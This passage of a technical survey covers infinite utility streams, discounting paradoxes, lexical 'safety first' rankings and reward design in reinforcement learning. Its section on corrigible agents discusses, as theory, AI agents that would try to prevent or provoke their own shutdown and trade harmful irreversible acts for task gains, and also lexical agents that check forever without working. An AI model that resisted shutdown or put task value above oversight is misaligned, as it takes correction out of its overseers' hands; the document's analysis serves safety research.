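The two proofs above depend on the prefix topology, which treats late changes as small. They fail in the *supremum topology*, where the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any single period, sup |xₜ − yₜ|. A stream with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere is at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, …) in the supremum topology, wherever the 1 stands. In the prefix topology, the distance is 2^(−(n−1)) if the 1 is in period n. Continuity is also a weaker requirement in the supremum topology, and even a ranking by long-run average welfare, which ignores every finite prefix, can satisfy it.

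Impatience nevertheless returns. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates, including continuity and stationarity, imply a preference for having good things earlier, at least for broad classes of streams. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, presents Koopmans's later version of the result, which has five postulates:

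- **Continuity** in the supremum topology.
- **Sensitivity.** The welfare of the first generation sometimes matters.
- **Monotonicity.** A stream that gives every generation at least as much as another is at least as good.
- **Independence.** The ranking of welfare levels for the first generation, for the first two, or for all after the first does not depend on what the other generations have.
- **Stationarity.** If two streams begin with the same welfare level, deleting that first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their order.

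A complete and transitive ranking of bounded streams satisfies all five only if it ranks them by a discounted sum, (1 − α)(u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …), with α strictly between 0 and 1. The main steps are as follows:

1. Continuity provides a real-valued U. Independence lets us write U as a term for the first generation plus a term for all later ones.
2. By stationarity, the term for later generations ranks their streams just as U ranks whole streams. With independence, this makes it a fixed multiple of U, so U(x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₁) + αU(x₂, x₃, …). A gain that is worth δ when generation 1 receives it is therefore worth α^(t−1)δ when generation t does.
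3. Suppose α were 1 or more. Giving this gain to each of the first n generations would add at least nδ. By monotonicity, giving it to every generation would add at least as much, whatever n is. But the utility of that stream is a finite number, so α must be below 1.

Finite anonymity would require α = 1. The impatience comes from representing preferences with a single real number, since infinitely many equal gains cannot have a finite sum. The supremum topology is not the source, because it does not favour early generations.

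The postulates do not fix the value of α, although small differences in it have enormous effects. Lauwers reports that at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, a one-dollar investment must return about $4 after 100 years, or $1.1 million after 1,000 years, to be worthwhile. At 2.7%, it must return about $14 or $372 billion, respectively.

Lauwers also describes a forest that can give every generation a welfare of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can hold back and live at 0.1, the next n can live at 1 by felling the trees, and everyone after them has 0. The discounted value of felling is 0.1(1 − αⁿ) + αⁿ(1 − αⁿ), which reaches 0.3025 when αⁿ is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the sustainable stream. If α is 0.99, the best choice is n = 79, and the forest is gone after 158 generations. A more patient planner, with α at 0.999, still fells the forest, but it lasts about 1,600 generations.

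Economists have often regarded continuity as a technical convenience. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, quote Kenneth Arrow calling one such assumption a "harmless simplification". They reply that continuity is harmless only on its own, because no finite set of observations could then refute it. Combined with other axioms, it can have further implications that are hard to identify. In Koopmans's theorem, for example, the five postulates together imply a preference for the present, though none of them mentions one.

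Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied both topologies. One theorem in the paper, which Diamond attributes to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of all streams with welfare levels from 0 to 1 satisfies all three of finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity in the supremum topology.

### No utility function, with or without continuity

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity altogether. As *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) recounts, they proved that no real-valued utility function satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Two welfare levels are enough for the proof:

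1. List the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has 1 if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be x(r) with a single 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, U(y(r)) is greater than U(x(r)).
2. Take any s greater than r. Infinitely many rationals lie between r and s, so x(s) has every 1 that x(r) has and infinitely many more. The stream y(r) has only one more than x(r). After at most one swap, that extra 1 is in a place where x(s) also has a 1. Strong Pareto then makes x(s) better than y(r), so U(x(s)) is greater than U(y(r)).
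3. The intervals from U(x(r)) to U(y(r)) therefore do not overlap for different values of r. Each interval contains a rational number, and no two contain the same one. But there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many rationals, which is a contradiction.

Diamond's theorem follows from Basu and Mitra's result. By strong Pareto, every stream x is at least as good as (0, 0, 0, …) and at most as good as (1, 1, 1, …). By continuity, some constant stream (c, c, c, …) is then exactly as good as x. Setting U(x) = c would give a utility function of the kind that Basu and Mitra ruled out.

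For an agent with finitely many possible observations, Basu and Mitra's theorem matters more than Diamond's. If there are finitely many welfare levels, any two different streams are at least a fixed distance apart in the supremum topology, so every ranking is continuous in that topology and Diamond's theorem rules none of them out. Basu and Mitra's theorem still applies, so a person who makes both demands cannot rank streams by expected utility, even with a discontinuous utility function.

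### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

A ranking does not have to come from a utility function, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete and transitive rankings with both properties exist. One can start from the *Suppes–Sen principle*, under which x is at least as good as y if finitely many swaps turn x into a stream that gives every generation at least as much as y. This ranking is incomplete, but by Szpilrajn's lemma it can be extended to a complete one. The lemma relies on a form of the axiom of choice, under which certain objects exist even though the axiom gives no way to construct them.

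Later work showed that this reliance is unavoidable. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2010) proved that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies both demands. Zame also showed that no such ranking is measurable. To see why, suppose one is measurable. Choose two streams x and y at random by tossing a fair coin for each generation's welfare in each stream.

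1. Rearranging finitely many generations, in the same way in both streams, does not affect which stream is better. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event with this property has probability 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, "x is better than y" is as likely as "y is better than x". They cannot both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. Two random streams are therefore equally good with probability 1, which means that some single class of equally good streams contains a random stream with probability 1.
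3. Take a random stream and change the first generation's welfare from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The result is again a random stream, so with probability 1 both versions belong to that class. But strong Pareto makes one of them better than the other.

For an agent with such a ranking, the probability that one policy turns out better than another does not exist in cases like this. According to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, the axioms behind almost all of formal economics also do not settle whether such a ranking exists. Greinecker and Nielsen have since published a counterexample to the paper's first theorem, but its core results still hold.

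Weakening strong Pareto does not always help. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) studies a condition that requires one history to rank above another only when, roughly, the share of generations that gain approaches 100%. Depending on the possible welfare levels, either a ranking that satisfies both this condition and anonymity can be represented by a utility function with an explicit formula, or no such ranking can be constructed. In the second case, a policymaker cannot use the ranking even if it is proved to exist.

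### Rankings that can be written down

Lauwers concludes that an explicit ranking can have at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto property. Many economists therefore give up completeness. The Suppes–Sen principle is one incomplete ranking, and there are several bolder ones:

- **Overtaking**, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965. In one common version, x is at least as good as y if, from some date on, the total welfare so far in x is never below that in y.
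- **Vanishing discounting**, the subject of *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. Here x is at least as good as y if the discounted sum of the differences xₜ − yₜ has a lim inf of at least 0 as the discount factor α approaches 1.
- **Long-run average.** The better stream is the one with the higher limit of (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. Researchers in reinforcement learning also use this quantity as a training objective.

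The rules disagree about which streams are comparable:

| Streams compared | Suppes–Sen | Overtaking | Vanishing discounting | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, 0, …) | first is better | first is better | first is better | tied |
| 1, 0 repeated and 0, 1 repeated | unranked | first is better | first is better | tied |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 repeated and 0, 1, 1, 0 repeated | unranked | unranked | tied | tied |
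| 1 in period 1, 0 in periods 2–10, 1 in periods 11–100, and so on; and the same with 0 and 1 exchanged | unranked | unranked | unranked | unranked |

In the third row, the first stream's lead in total welfare cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0, so neither stream stays ahead. The discounted difference is (1 − α)/(1 + α²), which goes to 0 as α approaches 1. In the last row, 91% of the first 100 generations in the first stream have a welfare of 1, but only 9.1% of the first 1,000 do. The average keeps swinging between roughly these values, so it has no limit, and the discounted difference swings between large gains and large losses.

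Overtaking satisfies both original demands, so no utility function can represent it. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove this for every topology in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

Some people will also object to its verdict in the second row, because exchanging each odd generation with the next one turns either stream into the other. *Permutation invariance* requires that rearranging two streams in the same way never changes which is better, even if the rearrangement moves infinitely many generations. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations* shows that some incomplete rankings satisfy both this and strong Pareto, but no complete ranking does. Let A be 1, 0 repeated and B be 0, 1 repeated. If one were better, the same exchange would make the other better, so a complete ranking must tie them. Let A⁺ be A with generation 2 raised to 1. Leaving generation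 2 alone and exchanging 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8 and so on turns A⁺ into B and B into A⁺, so these are tied too. Since A and A⁺ are both tied with B, they must be tied with each other, but strong Pareto makes A⁺ better.

The long-run average violates strong Pareto because changes to finitely many generations do not affect it. Even a benefit to generations 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on leaves it unchanged. The average does satisfy strong Pareto on streams that repeat a finite block for ever, because a benefit to one generation in the block recurs in every repetition and so raises the average. Li and Wakker characterise the average by axioms on such streams and then extend it to others whose average exists. They need no continuity assumption, but they need an Archimedean axiom, under which enough repetitions of any advantage outweigh any fixed disadvantage.

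Another compromise, *almost weak Pareto*, requires an improvement only when all but finitely many generations gain. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, find that a real-valued utility function U can satisfy this and finite anonymity exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no sequence that, like the integers, rises endlessly in one direction and falls endlessly in the other. If there are only finitely many levels, U can be the lowest level that occurs infinitely often, which must rise when all but finitely many generations gain. But if everyone has 0 and every second generation rises to 1, U stays at 0 because infinitely many generations still have 0.

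Graciela Chichilnisky proposed adding a discounted sum to a measure of the long run. With equal weights on the discounted sum and the long-run average, and α = 0.99, felling the forest is worth about 0.15 and preserving it 0.25. This ranking favours preserving the forest and satisfies strong Pareto, but the discounted sum gives earlier generations more weight, so finite anonymity fails.

### An economy that saves for ever

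Impartiality can also bring back perpetual deferral. *On the concept of optimal economic growth* (Koopmans 1965) analyses an economy that divides its output between consumption and investment while its population grows at a constant rate. The *golden rule* level is the highest consumption per head that this economy can sustain for ever. At this level, the return on capital equals the population's growth rate. So if people now give up one unit of consumption per head for a short time, the extra capital keeps pace with the population, and any later generation can consume one extra unit per head for an equally short time.

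Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and everyone's welfare counts equally. A generation living 100 years from now is 2.7 times as large as the present one, so moving extra consumption to it increases total welfare. After 1,000 years the population is about 22,000 times as large. Koopmans wrote that it "will always increase utility to delay still further". *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) describes the limit, in which the economy saves everything and nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

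The splurge works like the growing prize, except that its value has no upper limit. The value jumps down at the path that always saves. The overtaking criterion does not identify a best time to splurge, because a later splurge overtakes an earlier one.

Koopmans found that a best path exists if each generation counts equally, whatever its size. If the population grows, each person in a later generation then counts for less. The planner adds up how far welfare falls short of the golden rule level, so that the sum can converge. Koopmans took the result as a sign that, when the future has no end, mathematics limits which ethical principles people can adopt.

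Shiell objects that a benevolent planner should care about people more than about periods, and keeps the weighting by population. To ensure that a best path exists, Shiell excludes every path along which consumption per head ever falls. A splurge uses up capital and leads to such a fall, so the exclusion removes any reason to save for one. This gives up the Pareto principle, because more consumption no longer always makes a path better.

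A risk of extinction can also end the deferral. If the economy has a probability δ of ending each year, the chance that anyone will enjoy the splurge after t years is about e^(−δt), while the population by then has grown by a factor of e^(nt), where n is its growth rate. Delay is therefore no longer worthwhile once δ exceeds n. As with the breakable button, this solution works only while the risk remains. Hammond and Stern (2018) derive a utilitarian objective that treats individuals equally when the population is variable and uncertain, so risk can enter the calculation without favoring people who live earlier.

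According to Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, economists often cite two reasons to discount, the postponed splurge and the enormous sacrifices that impartiality seems to demand of the present. These objections are separate. Arrow worried that if an investment yields benefits forever, maximizing an undiscounted sum would require the first generation to give up nearly everything. That sacrifice would benefit later people, and a long but finite future could demand a similar one. The postponed splurge, however, requires sacrifices that benefit nobody, and it arises only when there is no last date.

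### What a continuous agent can keep

An agent that ranks policies by expected utility cannot both treat all dates equally and satisfy strong Pareto, whether or not its utility is continuous. If it gives up both continuity and strong Pareto, it can treat all dates equally, for example by using the lowest welfare level that occurs infinitely often as its utility.

Continuity in the prefix topology rules that out too, because every continuous utility function that satisfies finite anonymity is constant. To prove this for finitely many welfare levels, take a stream x in which every level occurs infinitely often. Finitely many swaps can make x begin with any prefix, and by finite anonymity the resulting stream is exactly as good as x. Every stream therefore has streams as good as x arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity it has the same utility as x.

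A continuous agent can be only approximately impartial, though the approximation may be very good. If α is 1 − 10^(−9), the weights of any two of the first million generations differ by at most 0.1%. The agent will nearly always agree with someone who simply adds up welfare when a choice's effects end within that time. The two can disagree about choices that affect the endless future. This agent would still have the forest felled after about 1.6 billion generations, although the sustainable stream overtakes every alternative.

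Upper semicontinuity permits exact impartiality in a narrow range of cases. Suppose each period is either good or bad, and let U be 2^(−N), where N is the number of bad periods, or 0 if there are infinitely many. This U does not depend on when the bad periods occur, satisfies strong Pareto among futures with finitely many bad periods, and guarantees that a best policy exists. But by the argument about rearrangements, any impartial, upper semicontinuous U gives its lowest value to every future with infinitely many good and infinitely many bad periods. It therefore gives the same value to a future with one bad generation in a million as to one where every second generation is bad. If each period has the same independent risk of being bad, however small, N is infinite with probability 1. An agent that faces such a risk under every policy is therefore indifferent between all policies.

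A designer might instead restart the discounting with each generation, so that everyone has the greatest weight in their own time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 now and loses half its value with each step of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Playing for ever is worth 1, working for ever 3, playing once and then working for ever 3.2, and playing twice and then working for ever 3.18. The agent therefore plays once and plans to work from then on. If it restarts the discounting at every step, it makes the same choice each time, so it plays for ever and gets the worst of the four outcomes.

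Both discounted sums and their total are continuous. The agent defers work because it replaces its utility function at every step. If it kept the original weights, play at the second step would be worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so it would start working as planned. But those weights suited the first step, and an agent that kept them while serving successive generations would apply the first generation's priorities to every later one. Pitis proposes a compromise, *historical discounting*, which gives up some consistency over time for more fairness between generations.

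## Safety first, whatever the cost to the task

The rankings in the previous section have no utility function because of how they treat an endless future. Even in a world that lasts a single day, a ranking can lack a utility function if it gives one aim absolute precedence over another. Suppose an agent ranks policies by the probability that a particular catastrophe never happens, and compares their expected success at its task only when those probabilities are exactly equal. Safety then has *lexical priority* over the task, just as the first letter of a word takes priority over the second in dictionary order.

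Putting safety first is an old idea in finance. As *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) notes, Roy proposed in 1952 that investors should minimise the probability of falling below a disaster threshold. The 2026 paper derives its lexical order from the difficulty of evaluating performance at all when a failure can be irreversible, rather than assuming it.

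### One part in ten trillion

Suppose option A has a catastrophe risk of 10^(−12) and a task value of 1, while option B has a risk of 0.9 × 10^(−12) and a task value of 0. The lexical agent chooses B and leaves the task undone because B's risk is lower by 10^(−13), or one in ten trillion.

An agent that subtracts 10^9 for a catastrophe values A at 1 − 10^9 · 10^(−12) = 0.999 and B at −0.0009, so it chooses A. With a weight above 10^13, it would choose B. But if B were safer by only 10^(−14), an agent with a weight of 2 × 10^13 would choose A, while the lexical agent would still choose B. No finite weight matches the lexical agent in every such choice. An infinite weight doesn't match it either, because every option with any risk is then worth minus infinity, and the agent cannot distinguish a risk of 10^(−12) from a risk of 90%.

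The ranking violates the Archimedean axiom in the same way as the unacceptable-risk ranking in the first section. No gamble between doing the task safely and a catastrophe is exactly as good as safely doing nothing, so no real-valued U represents the ranking by its expected value.

Even without requiring expected values, no real-valued function of policies can reproduce the ranking if the risk can take any value in some range and policies with the same risk can differ in task value. Each level of risk would need a separate interval of real numbers, which is impossible for the reason given in Basu and Mitra's proof.

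Hausner showed in 1954 that a list of expected utilities can replace the single number. For gambles over finitely many outcomes, a ranking is complete, transitive and independent exactly when it compares such lists by the first entry in which they differ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem and adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. If the ranking of safe gambles satisfies the Archimedean axiom, two entries are enough. A safe outcome x gets (0, u(x)), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A gamble with a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of x and a 1/6 chance of another safe outcome y gets (−1/3, u(x)/2 + u(y)/6).

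The ranking stays the same if we add any multiple of the first entry to the second. We could therefore assign the unsafe outcome (−1, −1000) instead, so it makes no sense to ask how much task value a catastrophe destroys.

### Checking for ever

Task value matters to the lexical agent only when two options are exactly equally risky. Such ties are rare for an agent with realistic beliefs, because nearly every action slightly changes the probability of a catastrophe.

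Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* how demanding this is in ethics. Some philosophers hold that the best things in life, such as great works of art, outweigh any quantity of lesser goods. Almost anyone might produce a masterpiece, so if every nonzero chance of one counts, all charitable money should go to training artists and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

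An agent that can always lower its risk a little further may never start its task. Suppose acting at once would cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million, and each check beforehand halves that risk. Acting after t checks then has a risk of 10^(−6)/2^t, and never acting has none. The lexical agent's best policy is therefore to check for ever, and it follows that policy without ever doing the task. In deferral at the button, by contrast, waiting for ever is the worst outcome by the agent's own standards.

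A penalty on each check does not help if it reduces only the task's value. An agent that subtracts 10^9 for a catastrophe does respond to such a penalty. If the task is worth 1 and each check reduces that by 0.001, the nineteenth check gains 1000/2^19, or about 0.0019, and the twentieth gains half as much, which is less than 0.001. The agent therefore acts after 19 checks, when the risk of catastrophe is about 2 × 10^(−12).

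The lexical agent does act if delay is itself dangerous. Suppose the task would remove a separate threat that causes a catastrophe with probability 10^(−9) per step. A tenth check would lower the risk of acting by slightly less than 10^(−9), so the agent acts after nine checks. It can weigh one risk against another sensibly, but it gives the task no weight beyond its effect on risk.

### A best policy without the axiom

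The lexical agent still has a best policy in every environment if its task value is an upper semicontinuous function of the history. Let F(π) be the probability that policy π avoids the catastrophe forever, and G(π) its expected task value. The indicator function of "never a catastrophe" is also upper semicontinuous, so by the earlier existence proof, F and G are upper semicontinuous on the compact space of policies.

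1. By Weierstrass's theorem, F has a maximum, m.
2. Let K be the set of policies with F(π) ≥ m, which are the safest policies. If policies in K converge, upper semicontinuity implies that F is at least m at their limit. K is therefore closed.
3. A closed subset of a compact space is compact, so G has a maximum on K.
4. A policy that attains this maximum is lexically optimal. Every policy outside K is less safe, and no policy in K has a higher task value.

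The same steps work for a longer list of aims, even an infinite one. Each aim leaves a smaller set of policies, but every set is nonempty and compact, so at least one policy belongs to all of them.

An agent is lexically optimal if it never lowers either its attainable safety or the highest task value it can still get, after each prefix, from a policy that is as safe as possible from there on. This follows from applying the earlier proof about value-preserving policies twice.

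The condition is needed for the task as well as for safety. For example, if the task is to press the button with the growing prize, and pressing is harmless, all policies are equally safe and none is best. The proof does not use the Archimedean axiom.

Colaço Carr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for histories of a fixed length, under weaker conditions on the ranking. They want to explain learning from people's comparisons, a common way to train language models, without assuming an underlying reward. Their *Direct Preference Process* has finite sets of actions and observations, an environment that may respond to the whole past, and a ranking of probability distributions over complete histories. An optimal policy must be best from every prefix of a history that can occur.

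They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the ranking is complete, transitive and *consistent*. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing B with a third gamble is at least as good as mixing A with that gamble in the same proportion. The proof works backwards from the last step, choosing a best action at each prefix. By consistency, improving the branches of a plan never makes the whole plan worse.

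Without consistency, an optimal policy may not exist. In one counterexample, taking an action is good if a particular opening was guaranteed and bad if it was only one possibility. The best plan at the start is therefore to avoid the action, but once the opening has occurred, the best plan is to take the action, so no policy is best at both points.

Lexical priority is one of their examples of a goal that has optimal policies even though no reward function expresses it. The unacceptable-risk ranking is another, but it ranks gambles that carry any risk by that risk alone. If A and B were equally risky, the lexical agent would choose A for its higher task value, while the unacceptable-risk ranking would treat them as equally good. That ranking therefore violates independence too.

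Colaço Carr and colleagues assume a last step because people can only rank finite records of behaviour, and their proof works backward from that step. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in an endless process with finitely many states, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is lexically optimal from every starting state, provided every entry of the utility list is discounted. Their own Safety First utility does not discount the probability of safety, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the nested-maximum proof needs no discounting.

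### Is a catastrophe infinitely worse?

*Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom* (Jensen 2012) discusses Larry Temkin's argument about a sequence of ever worse outcomes, from A down to Z. Temkin sees reasons to reject the Archimedean axiom in extreme cases, where A is only slightly better than B but Z is far worse, because one might refuse any risk of Z for so small a gain. However, he argues that if we accept the axiom in easy cases, where all the losses are small, we are committed to accepting it in the extreme case too, given transitivity and a principle that lets us substitute equally good things within a gamble.

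If each loss in the sequence is only finitely many times as bad as the one before, the whole fall from A to Z is only finitely many times as bad as the fall from A to B. A lexical ranking therefore requires a point in the sequence where the next loss is infinitely worse than the one before. If the outcomes are numbers of deaths, there must be some n for which n deaths can be weighed against the task but n + 1 cannot.

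*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) finds a flaw in Temkin's derivation but supplies a better proof, which Jensen strengthens. The paper suggests that the axiom for easy cases may be the principle to question, because it leads to a sorites, the paradox in which removing single grains never seems to destroy a heap. Stefánsson (2022), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, considers people who maximise a continuous quantity, such as lifetime income, when nothing is uncertain. He argues that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, they cannot accept the axiom for easy cases and still refuse every risk of a catastrophe.

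A designer could answer that extinction differs in kind from other events because it rules out any recovery, so a line drawn there is not arbitrary. But an agent that gives lexical priority to preventing extinction would accept the certain death of all but a few thousand people to lower the risk of extinction by 10^(−13). This seems to me a stronger objection than the agent's neglect of its task.

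Another argument for the axiom is that agents who do not maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue dominated strategies, which leave them worse off than an available alternative, and that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid this. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* describes this argument and disputes it. The argument is weak against lexical agents. When finitely many things can happen and one plan is better in all of them, its list of expected utilities is also higher, so a lexical agent never chooses the worse plan. But the agent is still open to extortion. Anyone who can raise the risk of a catastrophe by 10^(−20) can demand that it give up everything it would have achieved at its task, and by its own ranking the agent should comply.

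### Large weights and risk limits

In a single finite problem, a large enough weight on risk can reproduce lexical priority. A problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many deterministic policies. Let g be the smallest nonzero difference in risk between two of them, and R the largest difference in task value. Any weight above R/g then gives the same choice as the lexical rule. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this kind of argument, comparing the finitely many corners of the solution set, to turn a lexical problem into a single weighted one.

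In the example with A and B, R/g is 10^13. Another problem may have a smaller g, so no single weight works for every problem. No weight works even for the checking example alone, because with any weight, acting after enough free checks is worth nearly 1 and never acting is worth 0.

Reproducing the best policy is also easier than reproducing the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study standard discounted rewards in a fixed environment. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. But no reward function ranks all policies lexically, except in degenerate cases, such as when the separate rewards already agree. This is because policies may randomise, so two of them can differ arbitrarily little in risk while their task values stay a fixed distance apart. Skalse and Abate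 care about the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must compare imperfect policies correctly.

Another compromise is a risk limit, under which the agent maximises task value among policies whose total risk over the whole history is at most some t. By the argument in step 2, the set of such policies is closed, so a best one exists if any policy meets the limit. With t = 10^(−11), the agent chooses A over B. In the earlier example, it acts after 17 checks if checking slightly reduces task value.

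Such limits also have drawbacks. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems violate independence as well as the Archimedean axiom. The best policy may have to randomise, and the best fixed rule for one starting state may not be best for another.

Applying the limit to each act separately is worse. Huemer points out that two acts may each carry a risk just below the limit while the pair exceeds it, so each is permissible but doing both is not. A court that convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit would still almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. An agent that acts for ever could run a small constant risk at every step and eventually cause the catastrophe with probability 1.

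Limiting the risk to each individual does no better. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war in several ways, and the limit is 10%. He may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people, because each inhabitant faces a risk of only 10%. Huemer favours finite weights, under which a reason of weight W that applies with probability p counts as pW. Such weights satisfy the Archimedean axiom.

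### Ordered objectives for corrigible agents

Recent proposals use a priority order to make an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts from a theorem by Thornley. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

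Benavoli and colleagues reprove the result for an agent that learns a person's preferences, first assuming that preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, then dropping this assumption. The agent should prefer to shut down when told to and to stay on when told to, and this preference takes lexical priority over the task. If following the instruction had only a finite weight, a sufficiently valuable task would justify evading shutdown. They show that lexical priority meets the requirements of the shutdown problem in their model, which covers decisions with finitely many possible states of the world.

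Lexical priority is less paralysing here than in the checking example, because many courses of action follow the instruction fully and the agent can choose among them by how well they do the task. But it has to be certain which ones follow the instruction. Huemer discusses a similar proposal in ethics, which absolutely bans only intentional harm and assumes that people can be sure of their own intentions. He doubts that they can, and adds that they may still be unsure whether the person they harm is innocent. Likewise, an agent that thinks there is a 10^(−15) chance that it misheard an instruction could keep checking.

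*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utilities. In order of priority, they reward deferring to a person, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅, so its preferences satisfy the Archimedean axiom.

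The weighted sum can preserve the priority order because task utility is bounded by B and deference scores cannot differ by small amounts. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it scores −1. Penalties for irreversible effects can be arbitrarily small unless a minimum is set, so the proof assumes a smallest penalty c and requires α₄ > 2Bα₅/c. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet all the conditions. If a harmful act had a penalty of only 0.001, it would lower the total by only about 0.2 under these weights, and the agent would accept it for a task gain of 1.

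Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round, in which the agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Every optimal policy waits, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and pursues the task within those limits. If the agent's learned utilities or its planning are imperfect, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the error.

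Another theorem extends the guarantee to T rounds and to copies that the agent creates, with a discount factor γ per round, but its assumptions are very restrictive. The safety margins between the weights must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total for one round. The margin for irreversible effects is below α₄, and the largest total is above 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The bound on violations also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten rounds, and it grows without bound as T increases.

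Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. One can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when a given computer program halts, so such a test would solve the halting problem. For a fixed number of steps, a randomised algorithm can check for violations in polynomial time.

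## Discounted reward and finite episodes

Most work in reinforcement learning never mentions continuity, semicontinuity or boundedness, because the usual way of adding up rewards guarantees all three. The agent receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 at each step t, and the *discounted return* of a history is

G = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where the *discount factor* γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also uses, keeps G between 0 and 1. The reward at step t may depend on the whole prefix up to that step. If it depends only on the latest action and observation, it is a *Markov reward*.

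Researchers seldom choose γ to express anyone's values. Leike introduces discounting to avoid a "technical problem", since an undiscounted sum of rewards may diverge. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nobody has shown a fixed discount factor to suit human preferences in general.

### Why the discounted return is continuous

Take two histories with the same first H steps. Their rewards agree up to step H and differ by at most 1 at each later step, so their returns differ by at most

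(1 − γ)(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = γ^H.

This bound goes to 0 as H grows, so G is continuous. For γ = 0.99, the first power of γ below 0.01 is γ^459, so nothing after step 459 can change the return by more than 0.01, and nothing after step 1,375 can change it by more than a millionth. The same proof works with any nonnegative weights that have a finite sum in place of the powers of γ, which is how Leike defines a discount function.

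The earlier results then imply that every environment has a best policy, every value-preserving policy is optimal, expected utility is always defined, and a learner needs only a bounded amount of data. A discounted utility can still be uncomputable. The earlier utility that depends on which programs halt is one example, with γ = ½.

The return also changes only gradually with the policy. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and prove that discounted Markov rewards always have this property, while temporal-logic goals and long-run averages may lack it. For example, a policy that presses the button with a one-in-a-million probability at each step is as bad as possible under "never press", but nearly optimal under the discounted version of that goal.

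Continuity is easy to lose again, for instance by setting a pass mark for the return. Suppose each press earns 1, and the agent passes if its return is above 0 and fails otherwise. Its utility then depends only on whether it presses at least once, so it is discontinuous. If γ is ⅓, each press outweighs all possible later presses together, so the return determines the whole history. Subramani and colleagues use this kind of encoding to show that suitable functions of a discounted return can express every utility function on histories.

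### Turning a continuous utility into rewards

For any utility function U, let δ_H be the supremum of the differences in U between histories that share their first H steps. U is continuous exactly when δ_H goes to 0. For any γ, the following construction expresses every continuous U as a discounted sum of rewards. The sum omits the factor 1 − γ, which only rescales the rewards.

1. For each prefix p, choose one infinite history that begins with p, and let m(p) be its utility. Let m₀ be the value chosen for the empty prefix.
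2. Write hₜ for the first t steps of a history h. Set the reward at step t to rₜ = (m(hₜ) − m(hₜ₋₁))/γ^(t−1).
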